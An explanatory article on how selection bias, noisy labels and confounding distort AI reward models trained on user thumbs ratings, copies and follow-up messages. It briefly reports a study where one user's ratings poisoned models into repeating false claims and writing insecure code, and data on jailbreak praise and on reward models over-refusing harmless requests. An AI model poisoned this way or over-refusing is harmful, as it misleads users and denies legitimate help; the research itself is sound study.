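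The name "missing at random" is confusing because the missing ratings in the second row follow a pattern, but the developer can see what the pattern depends on and allow for it. Suppose laptop and phone users each have 10,000 conversations, and the assistant satisfies 90% of laptop users and 60% of phone users, or 75% overall. If 2% of laptop users and 1% of phone users leave a rating, 240 of the 300 ratings will be positive, which is 80%. Calculating the rate for each device and then averaging the two gives the correct 75%.

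This doesn't work for ratings that are missing not at random. If delighted users rate more often than others, the developer would need to know which silent users were delighted, and the log doesn't record that.

### Chosen and assigned ratings

To find out whether ratings are missing not at random, researchers need opinions that people wouldn't have volunteered. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a study that collected such opinions in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played next. The researchers asked each participant to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They then compared these assigned ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants had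 already chosen to give.

Four and five stars were many times rarer among the assigned ratings. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference wasn't simply due to people changing their minds. The researchers used the ratings of 400 of the 5,400 participants to estimate how likely LaunchCast was to have a listener's rating of a song, depending on what that rating would be.

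| Stars the listener would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rating is on record | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was about 20 times as likely to be recorded as a two-star one. If listeners' real opinions were spread evenly from one to five stars, 66% of the recorded ratings would be five stars, 3% two stars and 4% one star. On a chart, these shares form a J, with a slight upturn at one star and a tall bar at five. Product reviews in online shops often have a similar shape, usually with more one-star ratings. People with lukewarm opinions may not bother to write a review, and people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, so the shape doesn't necessarily mean that most customers love the product.

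The LaunchCast estimates also combine two kinds of selection, because a listener had to hear a song before choosing whether to rate it. In a survey, 78% of participants said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about and 94% for songs they loved. Yet one-star opinions were only about half as likely to be recorded as three-star ones. The most likely explanation is that listeners had steered their stations away from music they hated, so the service rarely played it.

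The study has limits. The songs were chosen at random, but the participants were volunteers who had clicked on a link. Marlin and colleagues also acknowledge that the difference between chosen and assigned ratings doesn't prove on its own that ratings were missing not at random, since a better model of people's tastes might explain some of it. But 65% of participants said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

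A model that learned from the chosen ratings and ignored how the others went missing was off by an average of 1.21 stars on the assigned songs. When the researchers built in the chances from the table, the error fell to 0.71. The model did much worse when it had to learn those chances itself, even when it started from the table's values, because it tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars.

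### How honest ratings can reverse a ranking

Selection can make the worse of two styles look better even if every rating is sincere. Suppose an assistant gives plain answers in 10,000 conversations, satisfying 80% of users, and warm answers in another 10,000, satisfying 70%. Satisfied users tap thumbs-up 1% of the time after a plain answer and 3% of the time after a warm one, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to friendliness. Dissatisfied users tap thumbs-down 5% of the time in both cases.

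| | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 210 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 150 |
| No rating | 9,820 | 9,640 |
| Positive share of ratings | 44% | 58% |

Plain answers satisfy 1,000 more people, but a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to prefer warm ones.

A formula shows how little it takes to reverse the order. If *a* is the share of satisfied users who tap thumbs-up and *b* is the share of dissatisfied users who tap thumbs-down, then

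odds that a rating is positive = odds that a user is satisfied × (*a* / *b*)

For plain answers, this is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and for warm answers it is 2.33 × 0.6 = 1.4. The odds of satisfaction are about 1.7 times as high for plain answers (4 / 2.33). If *b* is the same for both styles, warm answers therefore score higher when their satisfied users are more than 1.7 times as likely to tap thumbs-up as satisfied users of plain answers.

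The developer also has to decide how to treat the 19,460 conversations that have no rating. Meta's reward model for hearts treated silence as a 0. In this example, that would count 7,920 satisfied users of plain answers as failures, and warm answers would still score higher, with a thumbs-up on 2.1% of conversations against 0.8% for plain answers. The developer could instead treat silence as approval and count only the thumbs-down. This correctly ranks plain answers higher, since 1% of them get a thumbs-down against 1.5% of warm ones, but only because dissatisfied users were equally willing to complain about both. If only 3% of dissatisfied users were willing to criticise a warm assistant, warm answers would get 90 thumbs-down to the plain answers' 100 and would wrongly rank higher.

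Some developers treat a user leaving the conversation as negative feedback. Pang and colleagues labelled a social chatbot's messages good if the user replied and bad if the user left. When they used this standard to choose messages, human judges saw no improvement, and the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%. The researchers suspect that controversial messages provoked users into replying once more.

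### Who stays silent?

No known study from 2025 or 2026 directly compares satisfaction between AI assistant users who leave ratings and those who don't. Indirect evidence from several studies is mixed.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that unhappy users react more often. They simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a public dataset of AI responses, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how unevenly users reacted. They also cite a live system whose ratings suggested that 34% of responses were good when the true figure was 83%. If reaction rates were the same for every topic, unhappy users would have to react about 9.5 times as often as happy ones to produce that gap. But the 83% comes from an earlier publication of the same correction method,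 so it isn't independent evidence. The LaunchCast listeners' recorded ratings were skewed towards praise, so complaints aren't always over-represented.

Participants in *ThoughtTrace* (2026) wrote down their reactions while chatting with an AI. Depending on the topic, 69% to 76% of these reactions were explicit approval. Users rarely express such approval in ordinary chats, so many silent users may be content. However, participants knew the researchers would evaluate their notes, which may have affected what they wrote.

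Haddad and colleagues' data from Asta suggest a more negative interpretation. First-time users who tapped thumbs-up tended to return, while those who did nothing with the results were the least likely to return. Some of these inactive users were probably disappointed, but others may have needed only one answer. Inactive users also aren't the same group as non-raters, since many people who gave no rating clicked on links to papers.

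Users may also stay silent because giving feedback is too much work. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants gave significantly more feedback to a chatbot whose interface helped them formulate it than to ordinary ChatGPT. If effort is the main obstacle, feedback will tend to come from people with more time or stronger feelings.

Users may not report some serious problems through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which people imagined receiving bad responses. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant responses, but when a response was potentially harmful or the problem seemed technical, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Some products also have a separate route for legal complaints. A reward model trained only on thumbs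 ratings could therefore learn from many complaints about unhelpful answers but few about dangerous ones.

The mix of rated conversations can also change as the assistant improves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025. They found a growing share in which the AI risked distorting users' beliefs, values or decisions. They caution that rated conversations differ from general traffic and may over-represent problems. The share may have grown because better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users leave fewer ratings about those. For example, if 900 of 1,000 monthly ratings concern failed tasks and 100 concern personal advice, halving the failed-task ratings raises the share about personal advice from 10% to 18%, even if the advice conversations haven't changed.

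### Insincere and hostile raters

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) studied what happens when some raters are dishonest. They trained a small classifier to recognise abusive messages, using labels from simulated users. Its error rate on test messages was 4% when all the users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

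The most effective filter in this test used each user's whole record. The researchers trained a model on part of the data, checked how often each user's labels disagreed with the model's predictions on the rest, and removed users who disagreed too often. They then removed any other labels that looked wrong. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 8% when they removed the trolls' data perfectly. Meta planned to filter training data by user in this way for its chatbot *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

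None of the six filters worked against one kind of troll, who submitted only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter, and five of the filters raised it.

Filters like these are harder to justify for ratings of AI assistants. The question of whether a message is abusive usually has a right answer, but a user who dislikes cheerful replies may sincerely disagree with most other raters. Removing that user's ratings would make the data look cleaner by deleting a minority preference.

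In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposed having several users rate the same message and using a statistical model to infer the correct label from the pattern of their answers. In experiments, this worked even when most raters were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. Someone who is reliably wrong is informative once the model has identified the pattern. But an AI assistant usually writes a new response for each user, so each response rarely has a second rater.

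A hostile rater may want to change a model in a specific way. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could alter a model for everyone if developers trained it on that user's ratings. The altered models repeated false claims and wrote insecure code. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine testing might not reveal the problem.

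The experiments used small models and a simulated training process, and hostile ratings made up a tenth of the training data. In a live product, their share would probably be much smaller. Hillel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a large volume of honest ratings would offer less protection than developers might expect.

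### How retraining narrows the evidence

When a company retrains its policy on user feedback, it also changes what later users can rate. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues) describes this feedback loop at Zalando, an online fashion shop. Products the current ranker puts at the top get extra clicks because of position bias. The next ranker learns from those clicks and favours the same products.

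The researchers tested a ranker that separated the effect of position from the effect of relevance. In a live test lasting several weeks, its top six products were on average 5.7% less popular than the old ranker's, and customers' activity spread more widely across the catalogue, by 3.1% on one measure. Customer engagement and financial results didn't change significantly. So the old ranker had been concentrating attention on popular products, apparently without much immediate harm to the business.

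A chat assistant has no ranked list, but how often it writes a particular kind of answer has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example starts by giving plain and warm answers equally often, and gets 90 ratings of plain answers per 10,000 conversations. After a round of training on the ratings, it gives warm answers 80% of the time, and that number falls to 36. Once 99% of its answers are warm, it falls to about two. If the developer then realises that the ratings are biased towards warm answers, the new log contains almost no evidence about plain answers to help correct the mistake.

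Retraining can also affect who leaves ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new releases may change which people use Claude and which of them give feedback. If people who prefer plain answers move to another product, the log no longer contains their opinions or the plain answers.

The loop can also correct errors. Pang and colleagues found that many of their feedback-trained chatbots asked users for information more often, and suggest that if a chatbot does this too much, feedback on the new version could teach it to stop. This works only if the fault annoys users enough to change their recorded reactions. In the example of plain and warm answers, more feedback wouldn't help, because each new set of ratings would be about 58% positive for warm answers and 44% for plain ones.

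## Can a reward model be corrected for missing feedback?

A developer who knows how likely each user was to leave a rating can correct for the missing ratings. The method is inverse propensity scoring, which also removes position bias from clicks. Here, the propensity is the chance that a user leaves a rating. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied the method to recommender systems, which predict how people would rate films, songs or other products.

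The same weighting would correct the bias in the example of plain and warm answers, where the warm style got better thumbs ratings although it satisfied fewer people. The table shows each number of ratings divided by the chance that a user with that opinion would leave one.

| | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted thumbs-up | 80 / 0.01 = 8,000 | 210 / 0.03 = 7,000 |
| Weighted thumbs-down | 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 | 150 / 0.05 = 3,000 |
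| Estimated satisfaction | 80% | 70% |

Both estimates are correct, even though most users stayed silent.

Schnabel and colleagues showed in a simulation that unweighted ratings can make the worse of two sets of predictions look better. They filled in a complete table of film ratings, then hid about 95% of it, leaving high ratings visible more often than low ones. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films. The other mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films, which is much less serious. Without weights, the first set had an average error of 0.011 stars on the visible ratings and the second had 0.173. Weighting the ratings gave estimates of 0.102 and 0.026, which matched the true values.

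The simulation used known propensities. When users decide for themselves whether to rate, the developer has to estimate them, and one way is Bayes' rule:

P(rates | opinion) = P(opinion | rated) × P(rates) / P(opinion)

Suppose users rate 1% of responses and 60% of the ratings are thumbs-up, but a survey of random users finds that 80% approve. This means users who approve leave a rating 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.75% of the time, and users who disapprove do so 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 2% of the time. The 1% and 60% come from the log, but the 80% has to come from people who didn't volunteer their opinions.

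For the LaunchCast songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated this last number from about 2,700 ratings, 5% of those that listeners had given to randomly chosen songs. They used the rest for testing. The weighted model was off by an average of 0.81 stars, compared with 1.15 for the same model without weights.

Another method predicts who would rate what from recorded facts about the person and the product. It needs no survey, but it assumes that ratings are missing at random. In a simulated coat shop with 290 participants, it reduced the error only from 0.92 to 0.86 stars.

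The Bayes' rule method gives all approving users the same propensity, which doesn't correct the ranking of the plain and warm answers. Across both styles, satisfied users tapped thumbs-up 1.9% of the time. Weighting every thumbs-up by that average gives an estimated satisfaction of 67% for plain answers and 78% for warm ones, so warm answers still wrongly rank higher. The developer needs a separate propensity for each style, and would first have to suspect that style affects propensity.

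### When the log contains only approval

Weighting works for ratings because some users give a thumbs-down. A log of copying has no equivalent, since users who dislike a response don't copy it, and neither do many who like it. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records, which list patients diagnosed with diabetes but not those who have it without knowing.

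The simplest assumption is that users are equally likely to copy any response they like. If that probability is *c*, then

P(liked) = P(copied) / *c*

If *c* is 0.4, a response that users copy 36% of the time has an approval rate of 90%, and one they copy 20% of the time has an approval rate of 50%. The developer can rank responses correctly by copy rate without knowing *c*, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order. To find *c*, the developer can look for responses that practically everyone likes, since their copy rate is *c*. Bekker and Davis call the existence of such cases local certainty.

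The assumption is unrealistic for an AI assistant. Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on implicit feedback that people copy useful factual answers into documents but seldom copy a conversational reply, however much they like it. If 60% of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, its copy rate is 30%. If 90% like a conversational reply and 5% of those copy it, its copy rate is 4.5%. No single value of *c* can rank the two correctly.

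### How ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates, separately for each response, the chance that a user will react. A copy requires both preference and action, which the method treats as hidden yes-or-no variables. These variables define four groups, only one of which produces a copy.

Suppose the current estimates for a response are a 0.6 chance that the user likes it and a 0.3 chance that the user is inclined to act. The predicted copy rate is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the remaining 82% of cases divide as follows:

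| Group | Copies? | Probability | Share of uncopied cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, inclined to act | Yes | 0.18 | – |
| Likes it, not inclined to act | No | 0.42 | 51% |
| Dislikes it, inclined to act | No | 0.12 | 15% |
| Dislikes it, not inclined to act | No | 0.28 | 34% |

The last column gives the posterior weights, meaning the probability of each group once the developer knows that the user didn't copy. If *y* is the estimated preference and *t* the estimated chance of acting, the weight for a silent user who likes the response is

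*y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*)

A copied response gets a preference label of 1, and an uncopied one gets 0.51 instead of 0 because about half of the silent users probably liked it. For the action estimate, the corresponding labels are 1 and 0.15.

One small neural network estimates preference and another estimates action. Both take their input from the same language model, whose weights stay fixed. Each round of training computes the posterior weights from the current estimates, then adjusts both networks towards the resulting labels. If users actually copy this response 30% of the time, the average preference label is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.66 and the average action label is 0.40. The predicted copy rate then rises from 18% towards 26%, and later rounds bring it closer to 30%. After training, the developer discards the action network and uses the preference network as the reward model. The procedure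 is related to the expectation-maximization method that search researchers use to estimate position bias.

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference network's loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would compute from users' true preferences. The proof requires the posterior weights to be correct, but ImplicitRM calculates them from its own estimates of preference and action, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make those estimates correct. They also assume that liking a given response doesn't make a user more likely to react to it, but the LaunchCast listeners' ratings suggest that strong opinions make people react more.

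### Two explanations for the same log

A copy rate alone can't show whether training has found the right answer. If users copy a response 8% of the time, 80% of them might like it and one in ten of those copy it, or only 10% might like it and four in five of those copy it. The table shows what ImplicitRM would do if it started from each of these explanations, or from the assumption that silence always means dislike.

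| Estimated preference | Estimated action | Predicted copy rate | Label for an uncopied response | Average preference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 8% | 0 | 0.08 |

In every row, the average label equals the preference estimate that produced it, so training doesn't change the estimate. More feedback on copies of this response wouldn't identify the preference, because all three explanations predict the same log.

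In practice the networks have to fit many responses at once, and they give similar scores to similar text, which rules out some explanations of the feedback. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) worked out how much this can help. They call separating the two probabilities "clearly impossible in general", but they prove that it is nearly possible if each follows a logistic model, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the response's features. The logged feedback then determines the two models but not which one describes preference and which describes action. To tell them apart, the researchers have to assume that one of the models has larger coefficients than the other.

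ImplicitRM has the same ambiguity, with more flexible models. Its two networks have the same size and input, and swapping their roles doesn't change the training rules. Nothing in the loss prevents the "preference" network from learning how likely users are to copy a type of response while the "action" network learns how much they like it. If that happened, the developer would train an assistant to write whatever people tend to copy.

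### What the experiments tested

ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in its tests. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets in which people or language models had judged responses, converted each judgement to liked or disliked, and hid some of the approvals to imitate a log of which responses users copied. They measured how well each reward model predicted the true judgements of other responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in those judgements that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time.

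| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain IPS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Stabilised doubly robust estimator | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Positive-unlabelled method with one reaction rate (NNPU) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain IPS did worse than the uncorrected baseline on HelpSteer and only slightly better on UltraFeedback. In these tests it weighted the examples but still counted each uncopied response as a dislike, so the wrong labels remained. The positive-unlabelled methods, which allow for users liking a response without copying it, generally did much better. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although some other methods had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

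The simulation was easier than a real log in that a simulated user's chance of reacting depended only on whether the true label was liked or disliked. Every liked response was therefore equally likely to be copied, which is the simple case with a single value of *c*. The experiments tested whether ImplicitRM can allow for silent approval, but not whether it can do so when people copy the factual answers they like but not the conversational replies they like.

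If *c* is constant, even a model that treats silence as dislike should rank responses correctly, given enough data. For example, if *c* is 0.5, the model will score a response with a 90% approval rate at 45% and one with a 60% approval rate at 30%. These scores are in the right order but too low, which reduces R², so part of ImplicitRM's advantage may come from getting the scale right.

Scale probably isn't the whole explanation, because ImplicitRM also gave better results when the researchers used the reward models to train other language models. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor makes little difference. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, a model trained with the uncorrected reward scored 0.84 and one trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.93, as judged by another language model. But the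 experiment's labels were ratings of how harmful each response was, so the simulated users copied only the safer responses. A real user who asks for malware may copy the most harmful answer.

The researchers also varied the share of liked responses that were copied. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the uncorrected model was about 0.65 when 10% were copied and about 0.10 when 90% were. Real feedback can be far rarer than 10%. For example, users of Meta's assistant gave hearts to about 0.1% of its responses. At such rates, nearly all the preference labels would come from the model's estimates about users who gave no feedback.

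### When the feedback itself is wrong

ImplicitRM assumes that users copy only what they like, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real users sometimes click by mistake. In March 2026, an overlapping team (Wang, Pan and colleagues) addressed such mistakes in *CausalRM*, which combines propensity weights with a loss that corrects for wrong labels.

The usual correction for wrong labels needs two error rates. Let *e*₀ be the chance that a dissatisfied user's rating comes out positive, and *e*₁ the chance that a satisfied user's rating comes out negative. Then

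true approval = (recorded approval − *e*₀) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Suppose 20% of users who approve of a response press thumbs-down by mistake, and 20% of those who disapprove press thumbs-up. If 62% of the logged ratings are thumbs-up, true approval is (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 70%. In training, a thumbs-up counts as 1.33 and a thumbs-down as −0.33, much as in the affine correction for trust bias. The propensity weights then account for users who left no rating. The paper reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests for harmful responses.

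The error rates are hard to obtain, particularly if they vary between responses. Suppose 70% of users like both plain and warm answers, but a fifth of those who dislike a warm answer give it a thumbs-up out of politeness. Recorded approval is then 70% for plain answers and 76% for warm ones. A developer who corrects both figures using an average politeness rate of 10% gets 67% and 73%, so warm answers still score higher even though users like both kinds equally.

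Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, criticise existing corrections for assuming that errors are equally common everywhere. They checked some public preference datasets with a program that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, the three datasets used to test ImplicitRM. It flagged 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Some of the flagged labels may be unusual but sincere opinions, so these figures are only rough estimates of error.

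Their alternative compares each label with the model's predictions for responses that have a similar meaning, and leaves out a fixed fraction of the examples, starting with those that fit worst. This could remove an accidental thumbs-down on a popular kind of answer. It wouldn't remove the polite thumbs-ups that users give to warm answers, because those match the labels on similar responses.

### What would tell preference from reaction

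To separate preference from reaction, the developer needs information that ordinary logs don't contain. The most direct way to get it is to ask randomly chosen users for a rating. If everyone answered, the developer would know the overall approval rate. If only 70% answer and 80% of them approve, overall approval could be anywhere from 56% (if the rest all disapprove) to 86% (if they all approve). If only 10% answer and 80% of them approve, the range is 8% to 98%, which is almost useless. Chai's random requests for star ratings have this weakness.

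A company can also change something that affects whether users react to a response but not whether they like it. Suppose it makes the copy button more prominent for a random half of users, and the copy rate for a response rises from 8% to 16%. At least 16% of users must like the response, so the explanation in which only 10% like it is wrong. But the true figure is still uncertain. Perhaps 80% like it and the new button raised their chance of copying it from 0.1 to 0.2, or perhaps 20% like it and their chance rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

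Bekker and Davis's method alternates between a preference model and a reaction model, as ImplicitRM does, but it instead restricts the reaction model to some of the features. For an assistant, these might be the user's device and the type of task. Phone users asking for recipes would then all have the same chance of copying a recipe they liked, so a higher copy rate would mean a better recipe. Comparing recipes with poems would still require some responses of each type that nearly everyone likes. If the developer leaves out a feature that affects reactions, such as a warm tone, the method will count its effect as quality.

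A small labelled sample avoids most of these assumptions. In the example of plain and warm answers, the developer could survey 400 random users of each style and find satisfaction rates of about 80% and 70%, give or take four or five points. The log shows thumbs-ups on 0.8% of plain answers and 2.1% of warm ones. Dividing by the satisfaction rates gives reaction rates of 1% and 3%, which the developer can use to weight the thumbs-ups in the entire log. The survey is too small to train a reward model, but it can correct a much larger dataset that is big enough. The correction works only for differences the developer thought to measure, and if paid annotators rate the answers instead of users, their standards may be different.

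### Which users received which responses

Even if every user left an honest rating, a reward model could be biased by which users received which responses. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a survey, treats preference learning as a problem of cause and effect, in which the prompt is the context, the responses are the treatment, and the user's preference is the outcome. The developer wants to know how users would react to a response if they were given it, but the log records only their reactions to the responses they received.

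The difference matters when users want different things. Suppose half of the people who ask about a piece of code are learners who want a long explanation, and half are experts who want a short one. The assistant remembers earlier conversations, so it gives each group the length they prefer, and 90% of each group approve. If only 30% of experts would approve of a long explanation, giving one to everyone would lower overall approval from 90% to 60%. A reward model that is given only the prompt and the response can't predict this drop, because long explanations have a 90% approval rate in its training data.

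The user's objective is a confounder here because it influences both the response and the reaction. Recording the objective would help only if some experts had received long explanations. Otherwise the log contains no evidence about how experts react to them, and weighting the data cannot supply it.

Random assignment removes this kind of confounding. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences* (2024) points out that when researchers assign texts to readers at random, as in many crowdsourced datasets, the data amount to a randomised experiment. The paper presents a method for training language models directly on such data, and uses a doubly robust version to reduce variance. A company could get similar data by randomly varying the length of its assistant's explanations for a small share of users.

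The survey also mentions a proposal to use instrumental variables, which affect a user's reaction only by changing the response the user receives. Random assignment to one of two models in an A/B test could be such a variable, provided the models don't differ in speed or in how the product displays their answers.

Randomising the responses doesn't control which users react to them, so the company would also have to ask a random sample of users what they thought.

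## Do users' follow-up messages give a cleaner signal?

Many users who never press a thumbs button still write another message, and in it they may explain what was wrong with the last answer. If someone asks for a script in Python and gets one in C++, they might point this out in their next message, whereas a thumbs-down would record only that something had gone wrong. A developer can turn the message into a low score for the C++ script, or have a language model write the Python version and train on that. Neither use removes selection bias, since users still choose whether to complain.

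### Finding the feedback

A language model finds feedback by reading each conversation and classifying the user's messages. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) have it look for praise and four kinds of complaint: repeating or rephrasing the request, correcting an error, pointing out an error without correcting it, and expressing doubt ("Are you sure?").

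The classifier makes mistakes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi hand-labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Stronger models probably do better. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured GPT-4o's agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the experts' agreement with one another.

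The amount of feedback also depends on how a study defines it. Several teams have used WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access. *WildReward* required strong evidence of approval or disapproval and found it in about 18% of follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, also counted requests such as "Could you provide more details?" It reported that about 36% of follow-ups were new attempts that included feedback. A request for more detail may mean that the answer was too thin, or that it was good enough to make the user curious.

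Politeness is another problem, because a user who has given up may still write "OK, thanks". *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from actions instead, since a shopper who politely gives up still doesn't buy anything. But it acknowledges that actions are biased too.

### From messages to scores

For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues had an open-weight language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then sorted a larger set of messages into five levels and used four of those levels as scores.

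| Level | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral or ambiguous | "Okay, next question." | Not used |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Because praise was so rare, the researchers also counted a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and had a similar meaning. This added about 12,000 positive examples, or 29%. They checked 20 of these messages, and 90% supported the assumption that they were positive. After they discarded the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 training cases.

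Some of these labels came from the classifier's own judgment of the answer, so the reward model learned partly from another language model rather than from users. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the classifier to mark a good answer as positive and a poor one as a rejection. This may help explain why roughly 30% of the final cases are positive, although negative messages outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1 in the first sample.

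The researchers trained the reward model by ordinal regression, which predicts a position on an ordered scale. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The final reward is

reward = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. If the user's message then puts the answer at level 3, the first two statements are true and the third is false, so the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or about 0.72. Training uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't assume that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

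For each test, the table compares the larger of two WildReward models (8 billion parameters) with whichever of eight conventional reward models did best. Some of the eight have 70 billion parameters.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard (correct answers against misleading style and length) | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE Correctness (factual accuracy) | 65.6% | 64.4% |
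| PPE Human (people's preferences) | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| JudgeBench (difficult pairs with a correct answer) | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| RewardBench (a general mix) | 86.0% | 95.1% |

WildReward did best on the test designed to detect reward models that favour length and polish. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. If so, complaints could counteract some of the bias towards length and polish, although the classifier's own judgements may also have contributed to the result. On RewardBench, WildReward scored lower than seven of the eight conventional models.

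The researchers also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. Reward models trained on the same number of cases did better when those cases came from ten times as many users.

### Complaints about refusals and praise for compliance

If an assistant refuses to help someone make a weapon, the user may complain, and a simple pipeline would give the refusal a low score. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model look for complaints that followed the refusal of a harmful request. It found about 572, or 0.3% of the data, and they corrected the labels. To measure the effect of this check, they trained another copy of their smaller reward model without it.

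| Training data | Accuracy when refusing is right | Accuracy when answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the check | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the check, the reward model usually preferred an answer to a refusal, whether or not the request was harmful. With the check, it usually preferred a refusal when the request was harmful, but it also preferred a refusal to a helpful answer for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. The average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless requests rose from 63% to 81%.

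A few hundred labels probably had so much influence because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled. Much of what the reward model learned about refusing may therefore have come from the complaints about justified refusals. A developer who checked a random sample of 200 training cases would expect to find fewer than one of these errors.

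The check covers only complaints, so it misses praise for answers the assistant should have refused to give. Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints, and random prompts. They used 1,000 of each from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the assistant for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue.

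Complaints were more trustworthy, at least as evidence of a poor answer. Refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, which suggests that most complaints were about bad answers. Liu and colleagues therefore used only complaints in their main experiments.

### Training on what the user asked for

Reducing a follow-up message to a score discards the user's explanation. To use the explanation, a developer needs a better answer to compare with the one the user complained about, and the easiest choice is the assistant's next reply. This assumes, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) states, that replies improve on average after feedback. In a particular conversation, the next reply may not be a better answer if the assistant misunderstands, the user has moved on to the next step, or the user now wants something else. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the replies before and after a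 complaint. Even when it was given the complaint, it rated the later reply higher in only 58% of cases from LMSYS and 74% from WildChat.

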